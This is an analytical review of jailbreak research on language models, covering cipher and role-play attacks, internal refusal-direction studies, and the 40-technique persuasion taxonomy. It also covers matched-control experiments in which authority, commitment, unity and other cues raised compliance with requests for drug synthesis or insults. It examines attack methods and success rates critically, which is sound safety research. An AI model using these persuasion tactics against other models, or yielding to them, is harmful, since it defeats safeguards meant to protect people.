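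Later work confirms the part of the forecast about reading. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put harmless biology questions inside 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 lost a third of its usual accuracy on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it was allowed the most reasoning. Opus 4.5 could also decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. This does not mean that stronger models are easier to jailbreak, since most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past the filters Anthropic now uses, and Franco's results for encodings are close to zero.

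The explanations are weaker at distinguishing kinds of attack. Wei and colleagues give demands about writing style as an example of competing objectives, and unusual output formats as an example of mismatched generalisation. One of their attacks asks for the answer in JSON, a format for computer data, so it fits both. They class role-play under competing objectives, yet Claude's resistance to it seems to have come from training on role-play, as mismatched generalisation would predict. Nobody outside the companies could see what the safety training contained, and the researchers acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect.

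Models that anyone can download allow a more direct test, because researchers can change their internal workings. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a jailbreak that moves a phrase inviting continuation from inside the user's message to just after it. They looked for attention heads that affected whether the jailbreak worked. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. On Llama 2, the jailbreak normally succeeded on 16.0% of AdvBench requests. Amplifying three heads that favoured continuing the text raised this to 64.2%, and amplifying three that favoured safety lowered it to 4.4%.

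This is good evidence that something like a competition takes place, at least in one small, old model under one kind of attack. But part of the result follows from how the researchers chose the heads. They sorted the heads by switching each one off and seeing whether the jailbreak became more or less successful.

Internal measurements can also distinguish a model that fails to recognise harm from one that recognises it and complies anyway. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, fed small Llama and Qwen models 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers they compute as they read. They then calculated

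v = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

and scaled v to length one. At the end of the user's request, v gives a direction that tracks whether the model registers the request as harmful. Just before the answer begins, the same calculation gives the refusal direction, whose strength tracks whether the model refuses.

Successful DAN prompts left the harmfulness signal strong but weakened the refusal signal, as the competing objectives explanation predicts. Requests hidden in computer code weakened both, which fits mismatched generalisation. Prompts from PAIR, a tool that uses a language model to keep rewriting a request, weakened the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model complied anyway. Neither explanation predicts that combination. These measurements don't establish what caused the jailbreaks to succeed, though for role-play *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*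 (2026) goes further by altering internal states and observing changes in refusal.

### Persuasion, distraction and wordiness

Competing objectives is the more natural explanation for persuasion, because a persuasive cue strengthens the case for helping without disguising the request. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) classifies persuasion this way, and places ciphers and less widely used languages under mismatched generalisation. But mismatched generalisation could also explain persuasion if safety training contained many plain requests and few with an expert's endorsement attached. Measurements inside the model could help decide between the two explanations by showing whether it still represents a persuasive prompt as harmful when it complies.

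Peláez-González and colleagues classify PAIR under competing objectives because its prompts give the model a secondary aim. But Chua and colleagues found that those prompts mainly made the model treat the request as less harmful, which complicates the classification.

Distraction could fit either explanation, depending on how the prompt uses the unrelated material. If the material only surrounds the request, no instruction competes with refusal, so mismatched generalisation is the more likely explanation. If the model has to answer the request to finish a harmless task, both may apply.

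Wordiness is the hardest of the three techniques to match to either explanation. None of the thirty methods simply restated a request at greater length, since the longer prompts all added instructions, tasks or characters. A prompt that only adds words gives the model no rival aim, so competing objectives would not explain its success. Mismatched generalisation could apply if safety training contained few requests in long, official-sounding prose, but such prose is ordinary English, unlike Base64. Peláez-González and colleagues add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for cases where small changes such as a paraphrase alter the model's behaviour even though its safety training covered the subject. Distinguishing this weakness from mismatched generalisation would require knowing how similar the safety training examples were to the new wording.

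## Forty persuasion techniques tested on chatbots

Few of the thirty methods that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023 gave the model an ordinary reason to comply, such as an expert's opinion or a plea for sympathy. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) built an attack entirely from such reasons in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They collected persuasion techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, had a language model rewrite harmful requests using one technique at a time, and sent the rewritten requests to widely used chatbots.

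### The taxonomy

The taxonomy has 40 techniques, grouped into broader strategies such as appeals to emotion and claims of scarcity. Zeng and colleagues list the same 15 strategies in their January 2024 preprint and in the version published that August, but the preprint gives the total as 13. Each technique comes with a definition and an example of using it to persuade someone to quit smoking. The researchers class 31 techniques as ethical and nine as unethical, according to whether the person being persuaded ends up worse off.

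These six give an idea of the range:

| Technique | How it works | Applied to "Call me a jerk" |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Gives reasoning that makes complying seem sensible | The user argues that hearing a mild insult is good practice in staying calm |
| Authority endorsement | Cites an institution or official body | The user says a psychology association recommends the exercise |
| Social proof | Points to what others do | The user says everyone else's chatbot agreed |
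| Negative emotional appeal | Tries to arouse pity, fear or guilt | The user describes a miserable day that only a silly insult could improve |
| Misrepresentation | Gives a false account of who is asking or why | The user pretends to be a playwright who needs the line |
| Threat | Warns of bad consequences for refusing | The user threatens to switch to another chatbot |

The techniques overlap in practice. Zeng and colleagues' published examples of emotional appeal, logical appeal, authority endorsement and misrepresentation all include an assurance that the answer will serve research or public safety. This assurance may account for part of each technique's success.

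Some techniques also suit a conversation better than a single message. "Foot in the door", for example, involves getting someone to agree to a small request before making a larger one. Zeng and colleagues sent only single messages, so they may have underestimated how well such techniques work.

### The broad scan of GPT-3.5

The first study tried every technique on one model, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 wrote three harmful requests for each of 14 categories of use that OpenAI prohibited, or 42 in all. Each request had 20 versions for each technique, which made 42 × 40 × 20 = 33,600 prompts. GPT-4 also scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The results give the share of prompts, not requests, that succeeded.

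None of the plain requests succeeded, but persuasive ones sometimes did in every category. It is surprising that the plain requests about political campaigning all failed, because GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of Shen and colleagues' plain questions about political lobbying. The strict scoring may explain the difference, since an answer that scored 4 counted as a refusal.

Logical appeal and authority endorsement worked best, succeeding more than 60% of the time in some categories. Threats were less effective. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) tested six of the forty techniques on five downloadable models in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, and the same two worked best. Authority endorsement succeeded 70.5% of the time on average and logical appeal 69.1%. Confirmation bias, which invites the model to agree with something the user claims to believe already, came last at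 57.3%. These rates are high partly because the requests came from Shen and colleagues' question set, which includes subjects that chatbots often discuss without a jailbreak.

In the GPT-3.5 scan, persuasion worked best on requests involving fraud and illegal activity, and less well on those involving hate, harassment and violence. Zeng and colleagues suggest that fraud and illegality are vague and hard for safety training to cover, whereas researchers have long had working definitions of toxic language. The scan used only three requests per category, so one unusually easy request could change a category's ranking.

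The best technique also depended on the category of request. Logical appeal worked very well for unauthorised legal advice and less well for political campaigning. Negative emotional appeal worked better for campaigning than for legal advice. If a developer trained a model to resist logical appeals, an attacker with a political request would lose little, and one who wanted legal advice could still try the other 39 techniques. The training would also inconvenience honest users, who often give reasons for their requests.

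### What the rewritten prompts asked for

Three people checked 240 of the prompts, six for each technique, and found that 92.9% used the intended technique correctly. Some prompts also contained older jailbreak methods. The user told the model to play a character in 10% of the sample, played one in 9%, and set up a fictional scene in 8%. If no prompt did more than one of these, about 27% of the sample relied on more than persuasion.

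The published figures do not show how often a rewritten prompt still asked for the same thing. When a model answers a softened request, counting that as a success overstates how far the model was persuaded. "Call me a jerk" could easily become a question about why people call one another jerks, which a model might answer without insulting anyone. In one of the paper's examples, a request for a racist joke became a request to analyse why such jokes rely on stereotypes. The answer included offensive jokes, but it also explained the stereotypes and rewrote a joke without them.

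### Up to 400 prompts for each request

The second study tested five models on the trimmed set of 50 AdvBench requests. The researchers based their prompts on ones that had already worked against GPT-3.5. For each request, they tried one technique after another, each in a new conversation, until the judge scored an answer 5. A trial was one pass through all forty techniques, so three trials allowed up to 120 prompts per request.

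The table shows the share of requests that succeeded within three trials, alongside two earlier attacks.

| Model | Persuasion | PAIR | Gibberish suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 68% | 30% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 42% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 54% | 0% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 4% | 4% |

PAIR, the automatic rewriting tool, also had 120 prompts, so the comparison with it is reasonably fair. The comparison with suffixes is less fair because Zeng and colleagues counted the steps of the suffix search as attempts. Those steps ran on downloadable models, and GPT-4 received only a few finished suffixes for each request.

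After ten trials, persuasion had succeeded on 92% of the requests with Llama-2 and GPT-4, and on 94% with GPT-3.5. These are the paper's headline figures, and they allow up to 400 prompts per request. If every prompt had the same independent chance p of working, a 92% success rate would require

1 − (1 − p)^400 = 0.92,

which gives p ≈ 0.6%. In other words, a model could refuse more than 99 persuasive prompts in every 100 and still produce the headline result.

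That does not measure how good the prompts were, because some requests were much harder than others. GPT-4's success rate was 88% after 120 prompts, and the seven extra trials, which brought the total to 400 prompts, succeeded on only two more of the 50 requests. If all requests had been equally hard, the rate would have reached 99.9%.

A determined attacker can use a program to send 400 prompts, so the figure describes a real risk. It is less relevant to the everyday users Zeng and colleagues had in mind, because few of them would write hundreds of arguments for one request. The researchers acknowledge that writing many such prompts is hard without training, and they withheld their rewriting model. They also did not report sending the plain request 400 times, so the ten-trial figures combine the effects of persuasion and repetition.

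Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. With 400 answers per request, a judge that wrongly gave a 5 to one harmless answer in 200 would do so at least once for about 87% of requests. GPT-4 does not seem to have mistaken outright refusals for harmful answers, since it gave no 5s to the 6,000 answers it scored from each Claude model. It could still have overrated vague or partial answers from the other models. An earlier study found good agreement between this judge and human raters, but Souly and colleagues found that it scored answers about 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Counting only the top score should have removed some of that excess.

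### Independent tests

Other researchers have had mixed results with persuasion. *HarmBench* (2024) reports the average success rate of a single prompt using one of five leading techniques. On its standard requests, the rate was 10.8% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in the same versions that Zeng and colleagues had tested, 0.7% for Llama-2 7B and between 0.1% and 0.5% for three Claude models. Plain requests succeeded more often than persuasive ones on GPT-3.5 (16.5%), slightly less often on GPT-4 (10.0%) and never on Llama-2 7B.

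Much of the gap between these figures and Zeng and colleagues' arises because these figures count each prompt separately. On Llama-2, a 0.7% chance of success per prompt would become a 57% chance of at least one success over 120 independent prompts and 94% over 400, close to the 68% and 92% in the original study. The match is partly luck, because the two studies used different requests, judges and rewriting models. The same calculation predicts a few successes on Claude, where Zeng and colleagues found none in three trials.

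Persuasion sometimes did worse than the plain request, and counting does not explain why. The persuasive wording may have softened some requests, and *HarmBench* scores an answer as a success only if the model clearly tries to do what the original request asked.

Souly and colleagues' results were more favourable to persuasion. They tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B and scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Most jailbreaks scored poorly, but persuasion and PAIR were among the few that drew useful answers.

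Results may vary this much because persuasion depends on the person or model writing the prompts. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) compared language models as attackers. Their success correlated most closely with their scores on the social-science sections of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and less closely with their science and engineering scores. This fits the idea that a good attacker needs some grasp of psychology. But the strongest models score well on nearly every test, and a multiple-choice test does not measure how persuasive a model is.

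### Whether more capable models are easier to persuade

Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4 was jailbroken slightly sooner than the less capable GPT-3.5. They suggested that a stronger model may be easier to persuade because it understands arguments better, at least in model families that are open to persuasion. Shi, one of the researchers, was more cautious in the recorded talk *Persuade AIs*, saying that better models are "sometimes more vulnerable".

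The original evidence is slight. GPT-4's lead of 88% to 86% is a difference of one request out of 50, and by ten trials GPT-3.5 was ahead by one. GPT-4 also led after a single trial, and its lead is a little more notable because the prompts built on successes against GPT-3.5. Still, two models could not establish a trend even if the gap between them were large.

Persuasion failed completely in three trials on Claude 2, a capable model for its time. Zeng and colleagues point out that Anthropic trains Claude partly on feedback from another AI model, which may have made it more robust. But *HarmBench* notes that the service outsiders used to access Claude also had filters they could not switch off. Those filters may explain the result as much as the model's own safety training does.

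Later tests do not show that more capable models are consistently easier or harder to persuade. *HarmBench* compared models of different sizes within six families, using four kinds of attack, and found no correlation between size and resistance. Persuasion succeeded on 0.7%, 1.3% and 0.8% of the standard requests against the three sizes of Llama-2. *The Trojan Knowledge* (2025) reports consistently poor results for five persuasion techniques against Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Claude Haiku 4.5, all much newer than GPT-4. Capability and safety training both improved in the two years between them, so a more capable model could in principle be easier to persuade and still refuse more often because of better safety training.

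In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco found that Anthropic's Fable 5 resisted persuasion better than the older Opus 4.8, while Fable 5.1 did worse than either. The models also differed in how often they returned an empty response, but leaving those out barely changes the result. Without them, the attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.7% against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1. Nobody has rerun the Fable 5 test with the attacking model used on Fable 5.1, so part of the rise could come from a better attacker.

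Fable 5's 0.42% is a success rate over all prompts, and at that rate the chance that at least one of 400 independent prompts succeeds could be as high as 81%. The 0.42% therefore cannot be compared with Zeng and colleagues' 92%, and these small percentages do not show that persuasion has nearly stopped working since 2024.

The best support for the idea that understanding matters comes from Mondal and colleagues' work on Indian languages. One model they tested, Llama-3-Nanda, learned mainly from Hindi and English text. Persuasive prompts succeeded 68.3% of the time in Hindi, against 26.2% in Bengali and 23.2% in Punjabi. This is a cleaner comparison than one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the model stays the same while its knowledge of the language varies.

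Even so, the gap may have little to do with persuasion. Mondal and colleagues point out that a model with weak Punjabi may write short or incoherent answers, which a judge is less likely to count as harmful. The model would then get fewer harmful ratings without refusing more often.

### Whether all jailbreaks are persuasion

Zeng and colleagues also suggest that every jailbreak may be a form of persuasion. Defences they designed against persuasive prompts also reduced the success of PAIR and gibberish suffixes. Attackers usually design a suffix to make the model start its answer with a word such as "Sure", so perhaps the string is an argument that only a language model can interpret.

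The shared defences are weak evidence for this. An instruction that makes a model more cautious would block several kinds of attack, whether or not they worked the same way. A summary that leaves out a gibberish suffix would also disable it without showing how it worked.

Claude 2's results are some evidence against the suggestion that fiction and argument act on a model in the same way. Persuasive prompts never worked on it in three trials, but hand-written templates that set up a fictional scene succeeded in 376 of 3,850 attempts. If the suggestion were right, Claude 2's resistance to argument should have protected it better from fiction. Fiction could still be a persuasion technique that Claude 2 happened to be weaker against, but if persuasion means any text that gets a model to comply, that claim is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything.

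Social scientists define persuasion more narrowly, as an attempt to change somebody's beliefs, values or attitudes through communication and without coercion. Translating "Call me a jerk" into Base64 is not persuasion in that sense, because the encoded request contains no new reason to comply. Chua and colleagues found that DAN prompts and requests hidden in code affected small models' internal signals differently, which also suggests that jailbreaks work through more than one mechanism. Giarrusso and colleagues condense the forty techniques into six groups and treat persuasion as one of seven families of jailbreaks, which fits this evidence better.

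### Differences between models

If models respond to arguments somewhat as people do, different arguments might work on different models. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of influence: authority, social proof, scarcity (people value what is rare), reciprocity (people return favours), commitment (people try to stay consistent with their earlier positions), liking, and unity (people respond to a shared identity).

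A language model rewrote each of the 520 AdvBench requests seven times, once for each principle. The researchers sent the prompts to six downloadable models. They counted a request as a success if any of its seven versions got a harmful answer, and compared the success rate with that from sending each original request once.

That comparison favours persuasion because it gives the persuasive attacker seven tries instead of one. The last column of the table shows the highest success rate the plain request could have reached in seven independent tries, given its success rate on one.

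| Model | Plain request, one try | At least one of seven persuasive versions | Plain request, seven tries (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19% | 72% | 78% |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 28% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 20% | 46% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 | 2% | 30% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 66% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 29% | 5% |

On Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, repetition alone cannot account for the increase, so the rewriting made a difference. On the other three models, repetition might account for the whole increase. The paper reports gains of 56% to 97%, but these figures are the increase divided by the success rate with persuasion. Phi-4's 97% gain is a rise from 0.77% to 29.42%, which is about 38 times the original rate.

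The ranking of principles does not have this problem, because each principle had one prompt per request. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues ranked them by how much useful harmful information the answers contained. Scarcity came first on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, authority on Gemma 3 and Phi-4, and unity on DeepSeek-R1. Reciprocity came last on every model except Llama 3, where authority came last. Reciprocity's low rank may be due more to the test than to the models, since a user who sends a single message has had no chance to do the model a favour.

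The researchers call each model's ranking its persuasive fingerprint. All six models received the same prompts, so badly written scarcity prompts, for example, could not by themselves explain why scarcity ranked differently across models. The rankings for Vicuna and Llama 2 are almost identical, and Vicuna's developers made its later versions by training Llama 2 further, so a model's ranking may come partly from its pretraining.

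However, the study did not test whether these fingerprints are stable. The researchers report no margins of error, although the average scores were as low as 0.07 out of 1 on Llama 2, which leaves little room for differences between techniques. They acknowledge that they used only one rewriting model and one set of requests. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in that set ask how to make a bomb. Zeng and colleagues found that the ranking of techniques varied by category of harm, so a different mix of requests could well produce a different fingerprint.

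The study's comparison with other attacks also suggests that the choice of principle may not matter much. Logical appeal, which is not one of Cialdini's seven principles, did better alone than all seven combined on four of the six models. PAIR beat logical appeal on four of the six, the opposite of what Zeng and colleagues had found.

*PsychJail* (2026) looked for similar differences in longer conversations, recording which kind of persuasion the attacker was using when each of four small models gave in. Llama 3.1 gave in mostly to logic and stories, while Qwen 2.5 also gave in to claims of credibility. Gemma 2 gave in almost entirely to stories, and Mistral to the widest range, including appeals to commitment and to the relationship between user and model. The techniques that worked on several models also transferred better from one to another, which suggests the differences are more than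 noise. The paper describes the idea that they amount to psychological profiles as a conjecture that still needs a controlled test. Neither study changed only the persuasive cue in a prompt, but a matched experiment in 2026 did.

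## Experiments that change only the persuasive cue

Rewriting a request to make it persuasive usually changes its wording and length too. To isolate the effect of persuasion, an experiment needs a control prompt that makes the same request in the same tone and context, at about the same length, but without the persuasive cue.

Such a matched pair splits the total effect of a persuasive prompt in two. If p is the share of conversations in which the model complies, then

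p(persuasive) − p(plain) = [p(persuasive) − p(control)] + [p(control) − p(plain)].

The difference in results between the persuasive and control versions shows the effect of the cue, and the difference between the control version and the plain request shows the effect of everything else in the prompt, including its length. Attack benchmarks measure the combined effect at best, so they cannot separate persuasion from wordiness.

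### The 2025 study of GPT-4o mini

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, wrote matched control and persuasive prompts for each of the seven principles of influence identified by Robert Cialdini, a co-author. The prompts asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to call the user a jerk or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

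In the authority pair, the user claims to have just spoken to someone who promised that the model would help. That person is Jim Smith, who knows nothing about AI, in the control and Andrew Ng, a famous AI developer, in the persuasive version. The model called the user a jerk 31.9% of the time when the prompt named Smith and 72.4% when it named Ng. The two prompts are almost equally long, so wordiness cannot explain the difference.

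Some of the controls contained a discouraging cue rather than no cue. For example, a recommendation from someone ignorant about AI could make a model less likely to comply than no recommendation would. The social proof control included the claim that only 8% of chatbots had agreed to such requests, compared with 92% in the persuasive version. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from the controls reducing compliance.

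The wording that both versions shared also had a large effect. Compliance with the insult request ranged from 2.1% to 90.4% across the seven controls. The social proof control had the highest rate, even though it implied that nearly every other chatbot had refused. It presented the request as part of a study and said the user did not mind. Three other controls gave a similar assurance but reached only 2.1%, 12.2% and 28.3%, so the mention of a study is the likelier reason for the high rate.

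For the drug request, the plain question succeeded 0.7% of the time. The control prompt for liking, which complimented human beings in general and asked for a favour, succeeded 99.9% of the time, so praising the model instead could raise the rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Three reasoning models and 126,000 conversations

The group then ran a larger experiment, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published in May 2026. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested three reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Every request was for help making one of six regulated substances. The researchers ran each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version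 500 times, which gives

3 × 6 × 7 × 2 × 500 = 126,000 conversations.

Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. The table shows the results for each principle, pooled across the three models and six substances.

| Principle | What the persuasive version changed | Control | Persuasive | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% | 10 |
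| Commitment | The model first answers an easier request of the same kind | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user has taken more trouble over a favour | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | The system is about to restart | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | Other students commonly look for the same thing | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | The model's sister asks, instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% | 22 |

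All seven differences are statistically significant. Taking each model separately gives 21 comparisons, all of them positive and 19 significant.

The number of conversations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Running one prompt 500 times measures the response to that wording very precisely, but the experiment used only one pair of wordings for each principle. If the cues made no difference, and each pair were equally likely to favour either version, all seven pairs would favour the persuasive version about once in 128 experiments. That is still good evidence that the cues matter, but several paraphrases of each prompt would have made it stronger. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) describes a control of this kind for a different task, in which models score arguments. The control uses five paraphrased prompts, all longer than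 the average prompt that mentions persuasion strategies.

The authority pair is the most closely matched. Both versions cast the model as a student who sees Marie Curie and a stranger nearby. If the harmless request replaced the chemical one, Curie would walk over in the persuasive version and ask the student to call her a jerk, while in the control the stranger would make the same request. Both prompts mention Curie, so a famous name alone cannot explain the ten-point difference.

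Changing who asks can still change more than the asker's authority. Unlike a stranger, Curie has an obvious reason to ask a student a chemistry question, perhaps as a test, so the model may have responded to the more innocent purpose her identity suggests. Asking for an insult would be a useful check, because a great chemist has no better reason than a stranger to want one, but the 2026 study did not include such requests.

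The unity pair has a similar problem. Wharton's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% on one substance when the person asking was a sister instead of a stranger. This 60-point increase comes from one of 126 combinations of model, substance and principle, and is nearly three times the average effect of unity. The control prompt also describes the woman as someone the model has never seen before, which could itself arouse suspicion.

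### The wording both versions shared

Compliance rates for the control prompts ranged from 19% for liking to 57% for social proof. This 38-point gap is slightly larger than the biggest effect of any cue. The controls with the highest rates contained material that might encourage compliance regardless of the cue. For instance, the social proof control already described the subject as common in university courses.

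The commitment control provides a useful reference point because, judging by the published example, it was simply the plain request. It succeeded 47% of the time. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking and reciprocity did clearly worse than that, and the one for unity did about the same. For authority, the split between cue and shared wording is

35 − 47 = (35 − 25) + (25 − 47),

so the cue added 10 points and the rest of the prompt took away 22. An attacker would have done better to ask the question plainly.

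The persuasive prompts that did not use commitment succeeded 46% of the time on average, one percentage point less than the plain request. Meincke and colleagues conclude that a malicious user can raise compliance by using universally known persuasion tactics. Their matched pairs support this if the user was going to send the longer prompt anyway, but they do not show that adding the whole persuasive prompt to a plain request usually helps. One possible reason the persuasive prompts did no better than the plain request is that their scenes about strangers and famous scientists look contrived, but the experiment did not test this.

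### Borderline requests and partial answers

The researchers took candidate substances from US federal lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals, grouped them by pharmacological category, and tested them all in a pilot. From each category, they then drew one substance for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

This makes the experiment more sensitive, because a cue cannot raise a compliance rate of 100%, and a modest cue may have no visible effect on a rate of zero. In an earlier pilot, GPT-4o either always complied with the control or never complied with either version in 22 of the 49 combinations of request and principle.

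The 16-point rise applies only to borderline requests. The persuasive prompts raised the odds of compliance (the chance of compliance divided by the chance of refusal) from 0.55 to 1.05, a factor of 1.9. If the same factor applied to a request that a model answers 1% of the time, persuasion would raise that to only about 1.9%. But the factor may not be the same, since a model could respond quite differently to the most dangerous requests.

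The scoring had three levels: refusal, partial compliance that named ingredients but withheld details such as quantities, and full compliance with specific details. The 2025 study had used a yes-or-no score, which suits an insult better than a long technical answer that hedges. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) describes the headline rates as compliance "in some capacity", which suggests that they include partial answers. Some of the 16-point rise may therefore come from answers that left out what an attacker needed. The scale rates how detailed an answer is, and its definitions do not require the details to be correct.

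A language model scored the conversations, and two people checked a sample of 70. The correlation between the model's scores and theirs was about 0.73, but with a sample that small, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. A correlation also doesn't show whether the model was consistently more lenient than the people.

Judge errors are less of a threat here than in comparisons between different models. Suppose the judge recognises a share s of the answers that really comply and wrongly counts a share f of the refusals. If s and f are the same for both versions of a prompt, then

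measured difference = (s − f) × true difference.

With s at 90% and f at 10%, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 16. If these error rates are the same for both versions, they shrink the measured effect of persuasion but cannot create one. The judge could create a false difference only if its error rates differed between the two versions, and 70 conversations are too few to rule that out for each principle.

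### Why the results do not rank the principles

Commitment had by far the largest effect, but its persuasive and control versions also differ the most. In the harmless form from 2025, the persuasive conversation begins with the user asking to be called a bozo. The model complies, and the user then asks to be called a jerk. The control contains only the request to be called a jerk. The persuasive conversation is therefore longer and includes an example of the model complying. Excluding commitment lowers the average effect of a cue from 16 points to 12.

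An earlier exchange can affect compliance by itself. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models for negative opinions about types of institutions, sometimes after a neutral factual question on the same subject. Every model complied less often after the neutral question, with a drop of about 18 points overall and 34.5 points on GPT-5 mini. Commitment had raised compliance on the same version of GPT-5 mini from 32.7% to 65.8%. So an extra exchange probably does not explain the commitment result, although the requests in the two experiments were very different. A better control would have the model answer an ordinary chemistry question first.

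The other principles are also hard to rank because each effect depends on the particular wording and the starting compliance rate. Scarcity raised compliance with the insult request by 72 points in 2025, when the user gave the model 60 seconds to help, but by only 9 points in the 2026 study. Meincke and colleagues warn against using either set of results to rank the principles.

The effect of a persuasive cue also depends on the model. Jordan's main experiment tested the door-in-the-face technique, in which a person makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. The technique raised compliance from 29.3% to 65.8% on Anthropic's Opus 5, about as much as commitment did in the Wharton study. It lowered compliance from 24.7% to 1.7% on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and made no clear difference on GPT-5 mini.

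### The "parahuman" explanation

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour parahuman, meaning that it resembles human behaviour even though the models lack human experience. They suggest two causes. Models learn from enormous amounts of human text, in which people often defer to experts, return favours and treat relatives more leniently than strangers. Developers then train the models on ratings from people, who tend to prefer polite and cooperative answers. The researchers consider this the most plausible explanation but say they don't know exactly why persuasion works.

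If models have learned human social patterns, their response should depend on whose opinion a prompt cites. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that citing a survey of people makes a model more likely to do something, but citing a survey of AIs has no effect. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) similarly found that human experts influenced models more than other models did when they had to pick one of two options. But the social proof cue in the 2025 study was a survey of chatbots, and it raised compliance with the drug request from 1.0% to 17.5%. Models may differ, or the wording of the survey may matter.

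*AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) also provides some independent evidence about authority. It reports that AI agents with lower status in simulated conversations were more likely to follow harmful requests.

Jordan's results fit the explanation less well. In the original field experiment, the door-in-the-face technique raised people's agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%. It lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance by 16 points, although that model had responded positively to all seven of Cialdini's principles. If models learn such habits from human text, either they do not learn all of them or later training can reverse some.

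Several of the effects could have a simpler explanation, because a persuasive cue often contains information about risk. A request that students commonly make may really be less suspicious than an unusual one, so a model that estimated the chance of misuse would respond to the cue without having learned any social habit. Liking and reciprocity are better tests of the parahuman account, because praise and effort don't indicate whether an answer is safe to give. But they had the smallest effects, at 7 points each, and each was tested with one pair of wordings, so a chance difference in phrasing could account for much of the effect.

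The Wharton experiments did not separate the two proposed causes either. Comparing a model before and after its training on human ratings would help, but the experiments tested only finished commercial models, which had been through both stages of training.

The models sometimes identified the attempt to persuade them. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user is trying to butter me up." Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when a model detects a tactic, much as people resist persuasion when they notice it. They therefore had to make some cues less obvious for the newer models, including the time pressure in the scarcity prompt.

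The researchers give no figures for how often detection happened or how much it reduced compliance. A technique may also backfire without the model detecting it. None of the 5,400 replies in Jordan's door-in-the-face conversations mentioned a persuasion tactic, including those from models on which the technique backfired. However, these were only the visible replies, and a model's reasoning might mention a tactic that its reply does not.

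The researchers rewrote the cues after learning that obvious ones could fail, so the positive results may not reflect what would happen with prompts an ordinary user would write. Jordan describes the 2026 study as preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to a plan before collecting the data. This limits their freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards, but it does not make the prompts more representative.

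### The smaller effect on newer models

Persuasion raised compliance by an average of 39 points in the 2025 study and 16 in the 2026 study. Meincke and colleagues attribute the difference partly to reasoning models being more resistant and partly to the insult being an easier request. The insult cannot account for much of the difference, because persuasion raised compliance with the 2025 drug request by 38 points, close to that year's average. The choice of drug might account for much of it, since the effect fell to 28 points when the researchers tried three more insults and two more drugs on GPT-4o mini.

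The GPT-4o pilot better shows the effect of changing the model, because it used the same experimental set-up. Persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33% in the combinations where the rate could move. If the other 22 combinations are counted as no change, the average increase is about 6 points, compared with 31 for GPT-4o mini on the same seven requests. OpenAI's version labels date the two models less than three weeks apart, and neither was a reasoning model. Since models of the same age can differ this much, the fall from 39 to 16 points need not reflect progress over time. The 2026 effect is also larger than the one on GPT-4o.

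The 2026 study also does not show what reasoning contributed, because the researchers left it on throughout. Their results show only that reasoning did not make the models immune. Measuring its contribution would require running the same prompts on the same models with reasoning off. The two studies also differed in their scoring, cues and choice of requests, any of which could have made the effect larger or smaller.

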